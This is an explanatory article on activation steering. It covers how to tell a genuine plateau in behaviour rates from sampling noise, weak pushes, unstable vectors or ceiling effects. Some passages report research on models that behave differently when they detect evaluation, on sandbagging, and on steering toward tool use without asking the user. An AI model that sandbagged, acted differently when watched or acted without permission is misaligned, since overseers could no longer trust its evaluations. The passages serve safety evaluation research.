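# Telling a Genuine Plateau from Sampling Noise When a Steered Model's Behaviour Stops Changing

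## Steering strength, behaviour rates and the problem of a flat line

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers find a direction in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, such as flattery, refusal or a gloomy tone. They add that direction during generation, usually at several strengths, and count how often the behaviour appears. Sometimes the count jumps at the first strength and then hardly moves at the next three or four. The experimenter has to decide whether the behaviour has really levelled off or the test was too small to detect a continuing trend.

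### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model). *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward an organisation's values, describes it as a running representation that each layer reads from and writes back to, and that the model uses to choose the next token. Editing the list partway up the stack therefore changes the output.

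A steering vector v is a list of the same length. If h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, steering replaces it with

h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number that the experimenter sets. At α = 0 the model runs unsteered, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the operation in this form and describe the basic difficulty with α: with too little the behaviour does not emerge, and with too much the model's performance collapses.

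The vector is usually the difference between two averages. The experimenter collects text that shows the behaviour and text that does not, runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each set and subtracts. For a concept such as "evil", Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 passages written under an instruction to display it and 500 generated from an empty prompt. In Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used version of this method, the two sets match item by item. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, pairs each question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it, so that whatever the two versions share cancels out. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) surveys other common methods, which use a single pair of prompts, the main axis of variation among many differences, or a shift confined to selected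 attention heads, which are components within a layer.

Subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built example sets in which about 90% of the texts came from one cluster of topics. A vector made from averages alone pointed largely in the direction of the topic, and its steering score fell by 46%.

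The experimenter must also choose which token positions to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position of the prompt, while Raj steers each token of the answer as the model generates it. To test steering strength, the experimenter keeps these choices fixed and varies only α.

### What one unit of strength means

The effect of a steering strength of 4 depends on the norm of the residual stream (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Norms vary with depth and between model families, so, as Xenos and colleagues point out, one fixed α would be a negligible edit in one layer or model and an overwhelming one in another.

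In an extreme case, Shi (2026) steered a Qwen model at α = 60 and a Llama model at α = 2 in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models represent moral questions. The two pushes were the same size relative to the activations they altered. The Qwen model was compressed to four bits, and Shi reports a typical norm of about 430 at the steered layer, against about 50 in uncompressed models. The push of 60 was therefore about 14% of the norm, which α = 7 would match in an uncompressed model of the same design.

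For this reason many authors report strength as a fraction:

relative strength = |α| × (norm of v) ÷ (typical norm of h)

Raj writes this quantity as η and Shi calls it the perturbation ratio. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scales v to length one and multiplies it by the layer's average norm, so α is already the fraction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps each vector at its original length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model's assessment of hazards, argues against using a full residual norm as the unit. Its residual norms ran from about 244 to 391 and its vector norms from 33 to 59, so one such unit would have pushed about seven times further than any contrast in the data. This is a good reason to avoid α = 1 on the fractional scale, but the scale itself is still usable, since a seventh of a norm is α = 0.14, the same strength that Shi used.

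Measuring steering strength in raw units can produce a false result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of several sizes with a fixed raw coefficient. The effect grew steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the same coefficient displaced the residual by 12% to 27% of its norm, depending on the model, with no regular relation to size. The trend vanished when they corrected any one of three choices: the units, the measure of the effect, or the use of one fixed layer and strength for every model.

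Models steered at the same relative strength can still respond differently. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad steered two models toward formal language and found that Qwen2.5-7B responded most at a relative strength of about 0.055 or slightly below, while Llama-3.1-8B kept responding up to 0.197.

Within a single model, layer and vector, converting α to a fraction of the average norm relabels the horizontal axis without changing the curve's shape. The fraction still helps in judging a flat stretch. A rate that holds steady while the push grows from 5% to 20% of the norm has been seriously tested, whereas there is little reason to expect the rate to move when the push grows from 0.5% to 2%.

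### Items, graders and decoding

To measure an effect, the experimenter runs the same full set of prompts or questions, called items, at several strengths. This is called a sweep, and *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already described the practice. Sweeps vary a good deal in size. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had models summarise 250 articles at each of eleven strengths from −5 to 5, which is large for the field.

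A grader then decides whether each response shows the behaviour, and the behaviour rate is the share of responses that do by the grader's judgement. The grader may be a person or a small classifier, but in much recent work it is a second language model with written instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues ask their grader for a yes or no. Xenos and colleagues mostly use scales, some of them from 0 to 100, and an experimenter who wants a rate from a scale has to pick a cut-off. Graders also make mistakes. When 23 people rated 296 of the responses in the study by Xenos and colleagues for the presence of the target concept, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the model grader's. That is decent agreement, but the two sets of scores are far from interchangeable.

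Some experiments don't use free text. Raj's main sweep covers nine strengths from −2 to 2 and records the probability that the model gives to one of two answer options. This measure detects small shifts that a yes-or-no label would miss, but the results may not carry over to what the model writes. Raj also graded open-ended answers on a scale of 0 to 4, using settings chosen on the two-option test. Steering toward flattery raised the flattery score from 2.29 to 2.77, but the refusal score was 2.51 with steering toward refusal, slightly below the 2.62 without steering.

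How the model chooses tokens also matters. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt at the same strength yields the same response, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and one response per prompt is enough. Raj's open-ended test uses greedy decoding, with 24 prompts per behaviour. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run can produce a different response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every strength. Averaging these 384 responses removes much of the random variation from sampling, but a different 12 prompts might have given different results.

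Greedy decoding and sampling can both make a changing effect look flat. Under greedy decoding, a token's probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the output, as long as another token remains more probable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that, under sampling, the words that express a concept can become more probable but remain too rare to appear in the samples, so the measured rate looks nearly constant.

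### Forty prompts at five strengths

Suppose an experimenter steers a model at five strengths, collects one response to each of the same 40 prompts at every strength, and has a grader mark each response yes or no.

| Steering strength α | Items showing the behaviour (of 40) | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 35% |
| 2 | 27 | 67.5% |
| 4 | 28 | 70% |
| 6 | 27 | 67.5% |
| 8 | 28 | 70% |

The first step, from no steering to α = 2, raises the number of items that show the behaviour by 13. Over the next three steps, the count rises by one, falls by one and rises by one.

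The natural interpretation is that the effect had saturated at or below α = 2, so quadrupling the strength added nothing. On that interpretation, the flat stretch is a plateau, meaning roughly that the true rate moved away from its unsteered value and then stopped changing by any amount that matters.

The same counts also fit a rate that is still changing. Each item is worth 2.5 percentage points, and if the true rate were 70%, counts from fresh sets of 40 prompts would typically differ from 28 by about three items. If the true rates at the four nonzero strengths rose steadily through 65%, 68%, 71% and 74%, the expected counts would be 26, 27.2, 28.4 and 29.6, and every count in the table is within two items of its expected value. A steady decline through 72%, 70%, 68% and 66% fits about as well. With 40 prompts, the shape of the line cannot distinguish a plateau from a slow climb or a slow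 decline, so it does not justify the claim that "the effect plateaus at α = 2".

The choice affects whether to steer harder and which strength to use. Braun and colleagues found that steering Llama 8B toward toxic language had no visible effect until the strength reached 2, so a sweep that ended at 1.5 would have shown a flat line shortly before the behaviour appeared, though in badly degraded text. A search that stops once the effect stops rising can therefore stop too early, as bamdad warns about Llama in particular. Steering also has side effects, which tend to grow with strength. Across 56 steered settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. On a true plateau, the lowest strength is best, since α = 2 produces the same behaviour as α = 8 with less damage. If the rate is still climbing, α = 2 gives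 up part of the effect, and if it is falling, α = 8 produces less of the behaviour and does more damage.

Whether a plateau is genuine matters especially in safety evaluations, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this awareness significantly affects how safely reasoning models act. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to write code differently under evaluation, then used steering to restore its ordinary behaviour, and suggested that evaluators could do the same. Anthropic (2026) tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased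 some misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. An evaluator can report such a result as the most that steering can reveal only if the rate has levelled off, and even then the claim covers only the vector tested. If the rate was still rising at the highest strength tested, the published figure understates what stronger steering would have uncovered.

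## What a plateau is and why steering effects level off

In the sweep of 40 prompts, the count stayed at 27 or 28 while the steering strength rose from 2 to 8. Whether this is a plateau depends on the true behaviour rate, which the counts only estimate. Write p(α) for the true rate at strength α: the share of responses that would show the behaviour if the experimenter had unlimited prompts of the same kind and unlimited responses to each. Before the sweep, the experimenter also fixes an equivalence margin δ, the largest change in the rate that will count as no change. The strengths from a to b form a plateau when two conditions hold:

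- p(α) differs from the unsteered rate p(0) by more than δ at every strength from a to b;
- the highest and lowest values of p(α) between a and b differ by less than δ.

The margin δ should depend on how the result will be used. The slow climb from 65% to 74% in the earlier example would count as a plateau with δ at 10 percentage points, or four items in 40, but not with δ at 5 points. The range of strengths also matters, because any smooth curve is nearly flat over a short enough range. "A plateau from 2 to 8" is a substantial claim, and it covers strengths such as 3 and 5 that the experimenter never tried.

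A plateau in the curve can have several causes. One is saturation, where more steering strength no longer changes the behaviour. Another is a ceiling, the highest value that the measure can record. If a grader scores flattery from 0 to 4 and every response already scores 4, heavier flattery cannot raise the score. A ceiling can also lie well below 100%. If 12 of the 40 prompts ask for a date or a sum and leave no room for flattery, the number of flattering responses cannot exceed 28, however strong the steering.

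*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares steering in chat and in agents. For this reason, it argues against comparing settings by the slopes of their curves. The ratio of two slopes depends on the strengths chosen and becomes unreliable near a ceiling. The paper favours measuring how far one curve has shifted along the strength axis relative to the other.

A non-significant trend is a test result, not a property of the curve. It means the data are consistent with a constant rate, but data from 40 prompts are often just as consistent with a rate that is still climbing.

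### From a flat line to a saturated effect

The step from "the line is flat" to "the effect has saturated" relies on five premises:

1. The behaviour rate really moved away from its unsteered value.
2. The true rates along the flat stretch differ by less than the margin.
3. More strength still delivers more intervention, into a model that still writes coherent text.
4. The measure has room to record a further change.
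5. This particular direction causes the effect, and an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not.

The premises about movement and the margin establish a plateau, and the rest are needed to attribute it to saturation. Any of the five can fail while the others hold.

A sweep may give a flat line because the rate never moved from its unsteered level. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

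The true rates may also differ by more than the margin, because with only 40 prompts the observed counts are compatible even with a steady climb from 62% to 76%.

Delivery can fail inside the model. Most language models rescale the residual stream at the entrance to each layer (normalisation), which can weaken an added vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports an example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector trained for layer 24 did worse than its neighbour at layer 25, and the gap closed when the researchers inserted the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation. The later layers had not received the vector's full effect, even though the experimenter had turned up α in the usual way. Delivery also fails when the text breaks down, because a response made of fragments can't usefully be judged as showing the behaviour or lacking it.

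The prompt can leave steering almost no room to change a model's behaviour. When Bigelow and colleagues put many examples of a persona in the prompt, the model's answers matched that persona almost all the time, at every steering strength.

Testing the premise about direction requires comparing the steering vector with other vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), plots its curves against a band from ten random vectors and leaves out settings where the output had degraded. The random vectors' effects also changed with steering strength, so comparing them at a single strength would not have been enough.

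### Why a concept's probability levels off

Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose theory of steering strength appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, start from a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to one concept, such as lowercase letters, capitals or Greek letters. Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept, and any token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another. The model holds one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to give every token a score. It has no attention or normalisation, and the theory assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data. The researchers acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

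The steering vector is a difference between averages, as it is in practice. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. M(z) is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others. Steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one.

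Now let F be the total probability of the target concept's tokens. The reweighting gives

dF/dα = g(α) × F × (1 − F)

where g(α) is the average M among the target tokens minus the average among the rest, each token weighted by its current probability. The product F(1 − F) is largest when F is one half and shrinks toward zero as F approaches 0 or 1. The concept's probability therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The solution is

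F = ½ [1 + tanh((r + ν(α)) / 2)]

Here r is the concept's log-odds before steering, log(F/(1 − F)) at α = 0, and ν(α) is the gap g added up from 0 to α. Tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Since g is always positive for the target concept, F never falls. Theorem 3.6 in the paper gives this result as an average increase per token.

Their Theorem 3.3 shows that single tokens behave differently. A token gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M over the model's current output distribution. Steering keeps raising that average past the M of one token after another, so most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising indefinitely.

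An invented example shows both results. Its vocabulary has two words for joy, "joyful" (M = 1) and "ecstatic" (M = 2), and every other word has M = 0. The last column is the share of 100-word responses that would contain at least one joy word if the model drew each word independently with the same probabilities.

| α | "joyful" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | Responses with a joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
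| 0 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 71.1% | 76.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 100% |

The probability of "joyful" peaks between α = 3 and α = 4, while the combined probability of all joy words keeps rising. The share of responses graded as joyful levels off much earlier than these probabilities do, because one joy word in 100 is enough for a yes from a grader that looks for any sign of joy. At α = 2, about one word in 13 is a joy word, and the response could still be a readable answer. At α = 5, more than nine words in ten are "ecstatic", but the grader would record the same result.

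Labels can also hide changes in a word's probability when that probability is very low. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this masking effect for sampled outputs. If the chance of a joy word at each position rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the share of 100-word responses containing one would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. A sample of 40 responses, or even 400, would probably contain no joy words at either steering strength. In this example, nearly all the visible change in the label happens while the chance of a joy word at each position is between about 0.1% and 5%.

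The theory does not explain why the rate in the invented sweep levels off at 70%. In the simplified model, the target concept's probability approaches 100% for every prompt. Differences in the prompts' starting log-odds make the average rise more gradually, but they don't lower its limit. A rate that stays at 70% while the strength quadruples must have another cause: some prompts hardly respond to the vector, the behaviour cannot appear on some prompts, the grader misses it, or the text has begun to break down. The second and fourth of these violate the premises about room and coherence.

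### The plateau at very large strengths

Real transformers have normalisation steps that the simplified model omits, and these produce a second kind of levelling off, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1. The residual stream carries the added vector αv to the end of the model. Every later layer adds its own contribution, but it normalises its input first, so that contribution stays bounded however large α becomes. At a large enough α, αv is much larger than the original activations and all the later contributions. The final normalisation then removes the length of the result and keeps its direction, which is the direction of v. As α grows, the scores for the next token therefore converge to fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt.

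This plateau is genuine, because more strength changes nothing, but it is useless. With every position steered, greedy decoding would choose the same token after every prompt, so all 40 items would get the same label and the rate would be 0% or 100%. With sampling, the rate could settle at any value, including 70%, and every prompt would be equally likely to get a yes. On a useful plateau, the prompt still determines what the response is about.

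Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, helps tell the two apart. In the simplified model, it grows with the square of the steering strength α near zero, so steering always makes prediction somewhat worse. In tests on real models, it rose this way near zero and levelled off at large strengths, as the proposition implies. If the behaviour rate and the cross-entropy are both flat, the output probably no longer depends on the prompt. The paper suggests searching only strengths below the point where the output clearly degenerates.

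Simple geometry shows roughly where the useless plateau begins. If the activation h has no component along v, and s is the relative strength, then the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and v is

s ÷ √(1 + s²)

The cosine is 0.05 at s = 0.05 and 0.196 at s = 0.2, so for small pushes it grows almost in proportion to s. Doubling the push from s = 4 to s = 8 raises the cosine only from 0.97 to 0.99. An experimenter who pushes by 5% to 20% of the norm therefore cannot attribute a flat line to this limit, although normalisation may still weaken a particular vector, as it did in the Qwen mathematics model.

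The cosine is the right quantity to watch if models store concepts in the direction of an activation rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models and four data sets by training simple classifiers to detect a concept. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance. When Aparin and Gaintseva held the angle fixed and changed the length by up to 20%, the steered behaviour barely changed, but a modest increase in length made strongly steered models considerably better at predicting ordinary text. Adding αv changes both angle and length, so reporting the angle reached at each strength would show directly whether a larger α had added more of the concept.

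### How closely real models follow the curve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to models with eight billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. At each steering strength, another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present in each of 384 responses. The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted in most settings, and the share of responses judged to contain the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.

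The paper describes the match for concept rates as partial, "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and lying gave a less clean curve than joy. In some settings, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the model drifted away from words for the concept.

The judge caused another departure when the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil. The measured rate rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came mostly from responses with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of this false rise. A sweep covering only that early hump could have shown a flat stretch even though hardly any of the responses were evil.

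The judge's standard instructions matter even more for plateaus because they allowed full marks for any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. This suits a test of the theory, which is about the probabilities of words. But the upper part of a curve of these scores can run from the useful plateau into the useless one without any visible change.

Bigelow and colleagues derived the same S-shape from different assumptions. They assume that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations, so adding the concept's direction at strength α shifts the log-odds in proportion to α. Equal shifts in log-odds change the probability less and less as it approaches 0 or 1. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B by asking whether it would say a given statement and recording the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their mathematical model, fitted to average behaviour, predicted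 results at strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98. The pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic personas. Outside those ranges, the response no longer increased steadily with strength.

An S-shaped curve is good evidence that a steering effect can level off, but only weak evidence about why a particular one did. Different theories can predict the same shape, and many processes with a lower and an upper limit would produce something similar.

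### Curves that rise and then fall

Beyond a certain strength, more steering often reduces the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, pirate talk, double spacing and imitations of Marie Curie, using coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The typical trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and were close to zero at the highest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

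These curves differ in shape from a concept probability that never falls, probably partly because the graders were measuring different things. Bas and Novak gave their grader a separate rubric for each trait, and a jumble of related words is unlikely to score well as an expression of extraversion. The judge in the S-curve tests was told to accept such a jumble.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a mechanism that covers both shapes. They suppose that training leaves activations concentrated in a limited region, and that the later layers handle activations less reliably the further steering pushes them outside it. The log-odds of the concept then depend on a gain proportional to α, multiplied by a validity factor that shrinks with distance from the region:

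log-odds = (kα + c) × D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−q)

Here k measures how well the vector lines up with the concept, and c and b are constants. Validity is greatest at α₀, and L and q set how fast it decays. At small strengths D is close to 1 and the log-odds rise in a straight line, as Bigelow and colleagues found. At large strengths the product scales as α^(1 − 2q), so the log-odds keep rising if q is below one half and fall back toward b if it is above. They level off for good only when q is exactly one half, although the curve can stay nearly flat over a wide range of strengths when q is close to that value.

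Xu and colleagues measured log-odds from pairs of prepared answers on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found curves with a straight section, a bend and a flat section. The formula fitted most of these curves very closely, but it has up to nine adjustable numbers when it covers both positive and negative steering, so a close fit does not show that the mechanism is right.

A peak can look like a plateau when the tested strengths fall on either side of it. If the true rate were 88% at α = 5 and fell away by 2(α − 5)² points, it would be 70% at both α = 2 and α = 8, and a sweep of only those two strengths would find no difference. The invented sweep partly guards against this because it includes α = 4 and α = 6. A peak of this shape would give a rate of 86% at each, or about 34 items, but the observed counts were 28 and 27.

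A broad, low peak is much harder to exclude. If the true rate, in percent, is 72 − 0.5(α − 5)², the expected counts at the four nonzero strengths are 27, 28.6, 28.6 and 27, which fit the observed counts very well. This rate varies by only 4.5 points between α = 2 and α = 8, so the range meets the definition of a plateau even with a margin of 5 points. But the effect has not saturated, because the rate falls to 59.5% at α = 10 and 47.5% at α = 12. The rate changes little between 2 and 8 because it is near its peak. Testing at 10 or 12, with a check on coherence, would do more to reveal this than extra sampling at the original four strengths.

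Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reports a peak of this kind. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B toward autonomy in 50 scenarios where it could use tools or ask the user for help. Steering raised the number of tool calls made without asking by 1.01 standard deviations at α = 2 and 1.04 at α = 3. Above α = 5, the model collapsed and made no tool calls. If the sweep had ended at α = 3, the effect would have appeared to level off at α = 2. However, the 95% interval at α = 2 ran from 0.60 to 1.43, so the effects at the two strengths could have differed considerably.

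A decline can also reverse as steering gets stronger. With Yap's vector for eagerness to use tools, the model made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios without steering, 58% at α = 2 and 26% at α = 3. At α = 3, it made more than three times as many calls as it did without steering, mostly web searches.

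## Flat curves that are not plateaus

Testing more prompts makes each measured rate more precise but does not explain why the rates are alike. A curve can be flat at any realistic sample size because the steering was too weak, the vector was faulty, the measure was already at its limit, or the text was too broken to grade. Weak steering or a faulty vector usually leaves the rate near its unsteered level. Broken text or a measure at its limit can also flatten a curve after a real rise, so either could explain why the invented sweep stays at 27 or 28 items.

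### Too little strength

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether awareness of being evaluated causes a model to sandbag, or deliberately answer below its ability. The researcher built a steering vector by contrasting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on prompts framed as evaluations with those on prompts framed as ordinary use. At layer 12, the vector scored an evaluation prompt above an ordinary one about 90% of the time, even when the wording was new.

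The researcher then prompted the model to sandbag on 300 multiple-choice questions and steered it at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Criteria fixed in advance required steering to change accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in the expected direction, and by more than random vectors of the same length did. From one end of the sweep to the other, accuracy changed by −1.77 points, or about five questions. The change was in the expected direction, but random vectors often matched it (p = 0.20 against 24 of them).

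The author does not conclude that awareness has no effect on sandbagging. The claim covers only strengths from −2 to 2, because steering at those strengths barely altered the model. On harmless prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered models was about 0.001. This quantity compares two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero when they are identical. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns it into a limit on how far any probability can have moved:

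largest change in probability ≤ √(divergence ÷ 2) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022

On average, steering at α = 2 could change the chance of a given answer by at most 2.2 points, and moving from −2 to 2 could change it by at most 4.5. If steering had as little effect on the test questions and the model sampled its answers, the effect could not have reached the 5-point threshold, whatever the vector represented.

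This limit is only a guide, because it comes from harmless prompts and because a tiny push can reverse a near-tie if the model always gives its most likely answer. At layer 24, the same strengths changed accuracy by 11.3 points, so accuracy on these questions could evidently move, though the change was in the wrong direction and no larger than random vectors produced.

With 3,000 questions, the researcher would have measured the small effect of a weak push more precisely. A stronger push would be more informative, and the researcher plans to test strengths of 3 and 4, up to the point where the text breaks down. Even those may be weak, because for small pushes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so α = 4 would raise it only to about 0.004.

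Other work also finds flat responses at low strengths. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scaled a steering vector down to the size of the change that the target task naturally produces in the activations. At that size, the vector's effect was near zero in both models tested, while at its usual, much larger size it changed their answers. In Llama, equally large vectors in other directions did not have this effect, so size alone does not explain the result.

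No single strength is enough for every vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions, and calibrated the strength for each feature separately because the useful range varied so much. An experimenter can check whether a curve is flat because the push was too weak by reporting how far the output probabilities moved at each strength, and by raising the strength until coherence begins to suffer. If the behaviour still hasn't changed by then, a weak push is no longer a good explanation.

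### A vector that changes when extracted again

In the same experiments that compared Qwen and Llama, bamdad steered Mistral-7B toward formal language and got a flat curve in both directions. The flatness at positive strengths proves little, because the unsteered score was already 4.83 on a scale from 0 to 5. Negative steering had plenty of room to lower the score but barely moved it, so Mistral seemed to resist steering for formality.

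To test this, bamdad repeated the extraction on different random subsamples of the contrasting text pairs and calculated the cosine between the resulting vectors. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

| Vector | Share of the pairs in each subsample | Cosine between extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 90% | 0.97 |
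| Llama, formality | 90% | 0.83 |
| Qwen, formality | 70% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, formality | 70% | −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 70% | 0.95 |

On Mistral, the formality vector reversed from one extraction to another, while the sentiment vector was stable and changed the sentiment of the output. A verbosity vector was also stable (0.93), so the fault was specific to formality on this model. More test prompts would only have measured the effect of a bad vector more precisely.

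bamdad calls the formality vector noise, but the cosines suggest something more structured. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 2/√d as its threshold for chance, where d is the number of dimensions. For Mistral's 4,096 dimensions the threshold is about 0.03, so a cosine of −0.81 means that two extractions found much the same axis with opposite signs. If that axis had been formality, a reversed vector would have lowered the score at positive strengths. The curve was flat both ways, so the axis probably represented something else.

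The extraction method makes this plausible. bamdad used vgel's software library, repeng. In *representation engineering*, vgel explains that it subtracts the activations of each negative example from those of its positive partner, then finds the main axis along which the differences vary (their first principal component). This axis has no sign of its own, so the software must choose one. The axis can also miss the concept altogether. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad considers pairs that all share the same positive prompt. The average difference is then the concept itself, but principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes more generally that the differences may vary most along a direction other than the shift from negative to positive examples. The same method produced the sentiment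 and verbosity vectors, so it doesn't always fail.

bamdad acknowledges testing only one vector for each combination of model and concept, and scoring formality with a crude measure based on word choice. bamdad claims only that a broken vector can produce a flat curve, and draws no conclusion about whether Mistral resists formality. Another weakness is that bamdad reports the Mistral formality cosines only at the 70% subsample, where Qwen's formality vector was also much less stable. bamdad argues that a sign reversal is a different kind of failure, which more data could not fix. This is reasonable, but a run at 90% would have tested it.

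The subsamples also overlap. Two random 70% draws from 69 pairs share about 70% of their contents, and two 90% draws share about 90%, so some of the agreement comes from shared data. Splitting the pairs into separate halves is a stricter test. In the cross-modal study, most vectors still agreed at 0.91 or better across halves, but some image vectors for emotion and spatial relations scored only 0.45 to 0.84.

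A fairly high cosine may not be specific to the intended concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion vectors for a speech model from two groups of speakers. One group's anger vector had a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's anger vector, but also 0.60 with its surprise vector. For sadness, the cosine between the two groups' vectors was 0.58 higher than the highest cosine with any other emotion. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

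A low cosine does not prove that a vector is useless, either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors with distinct directions but similar performance. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026), two methods of extracting a sentiment vector for Llama gave vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet the sentiment scores under them differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The paper concludes that very different vectors can have equivalent effects. However, the 0.19 difference compares one steered model with another, and it would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

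An experimenter should compare the directions of the re-extracted vectors and also steer with each one. *CircuitSteer* (2026) did both on Gemma 2 2B, using two random draws of training examples. The vectors agreed at 0.90 to 0.97, and both draws reduced toxicity and sycophancy by almost the same amount. If the vectors are stable and produce the same flat curve, the model or the measure is more likely to be the cause.

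### A measure with no room

When a measure is already near one end of its scale, it may not show an effect that pushes it further that way, though it can still show one in the other direction. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. They then steered the model toward "evaluation" and toward "deployment", and counted the answers that contained the sign.

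| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered toward evaluation | Steered toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

Steering toward evaluation raised the rate eightfold on HarmBench but had no apparent effect on MMLU. To choose their steering strengths, Donnelly and colleagues tested steering toward deployment on StrategyQA questions, where the unsteered rate was 98.1%, and steering toward evaluation on ordinary chats, where it was 4.4%. The rate therefore had room to move across nearly the whole scale in each test. When they steered toward deployment, it fell at every step, from 82.8% at a relative strength of 8% per layer to 29.6% at 14%.

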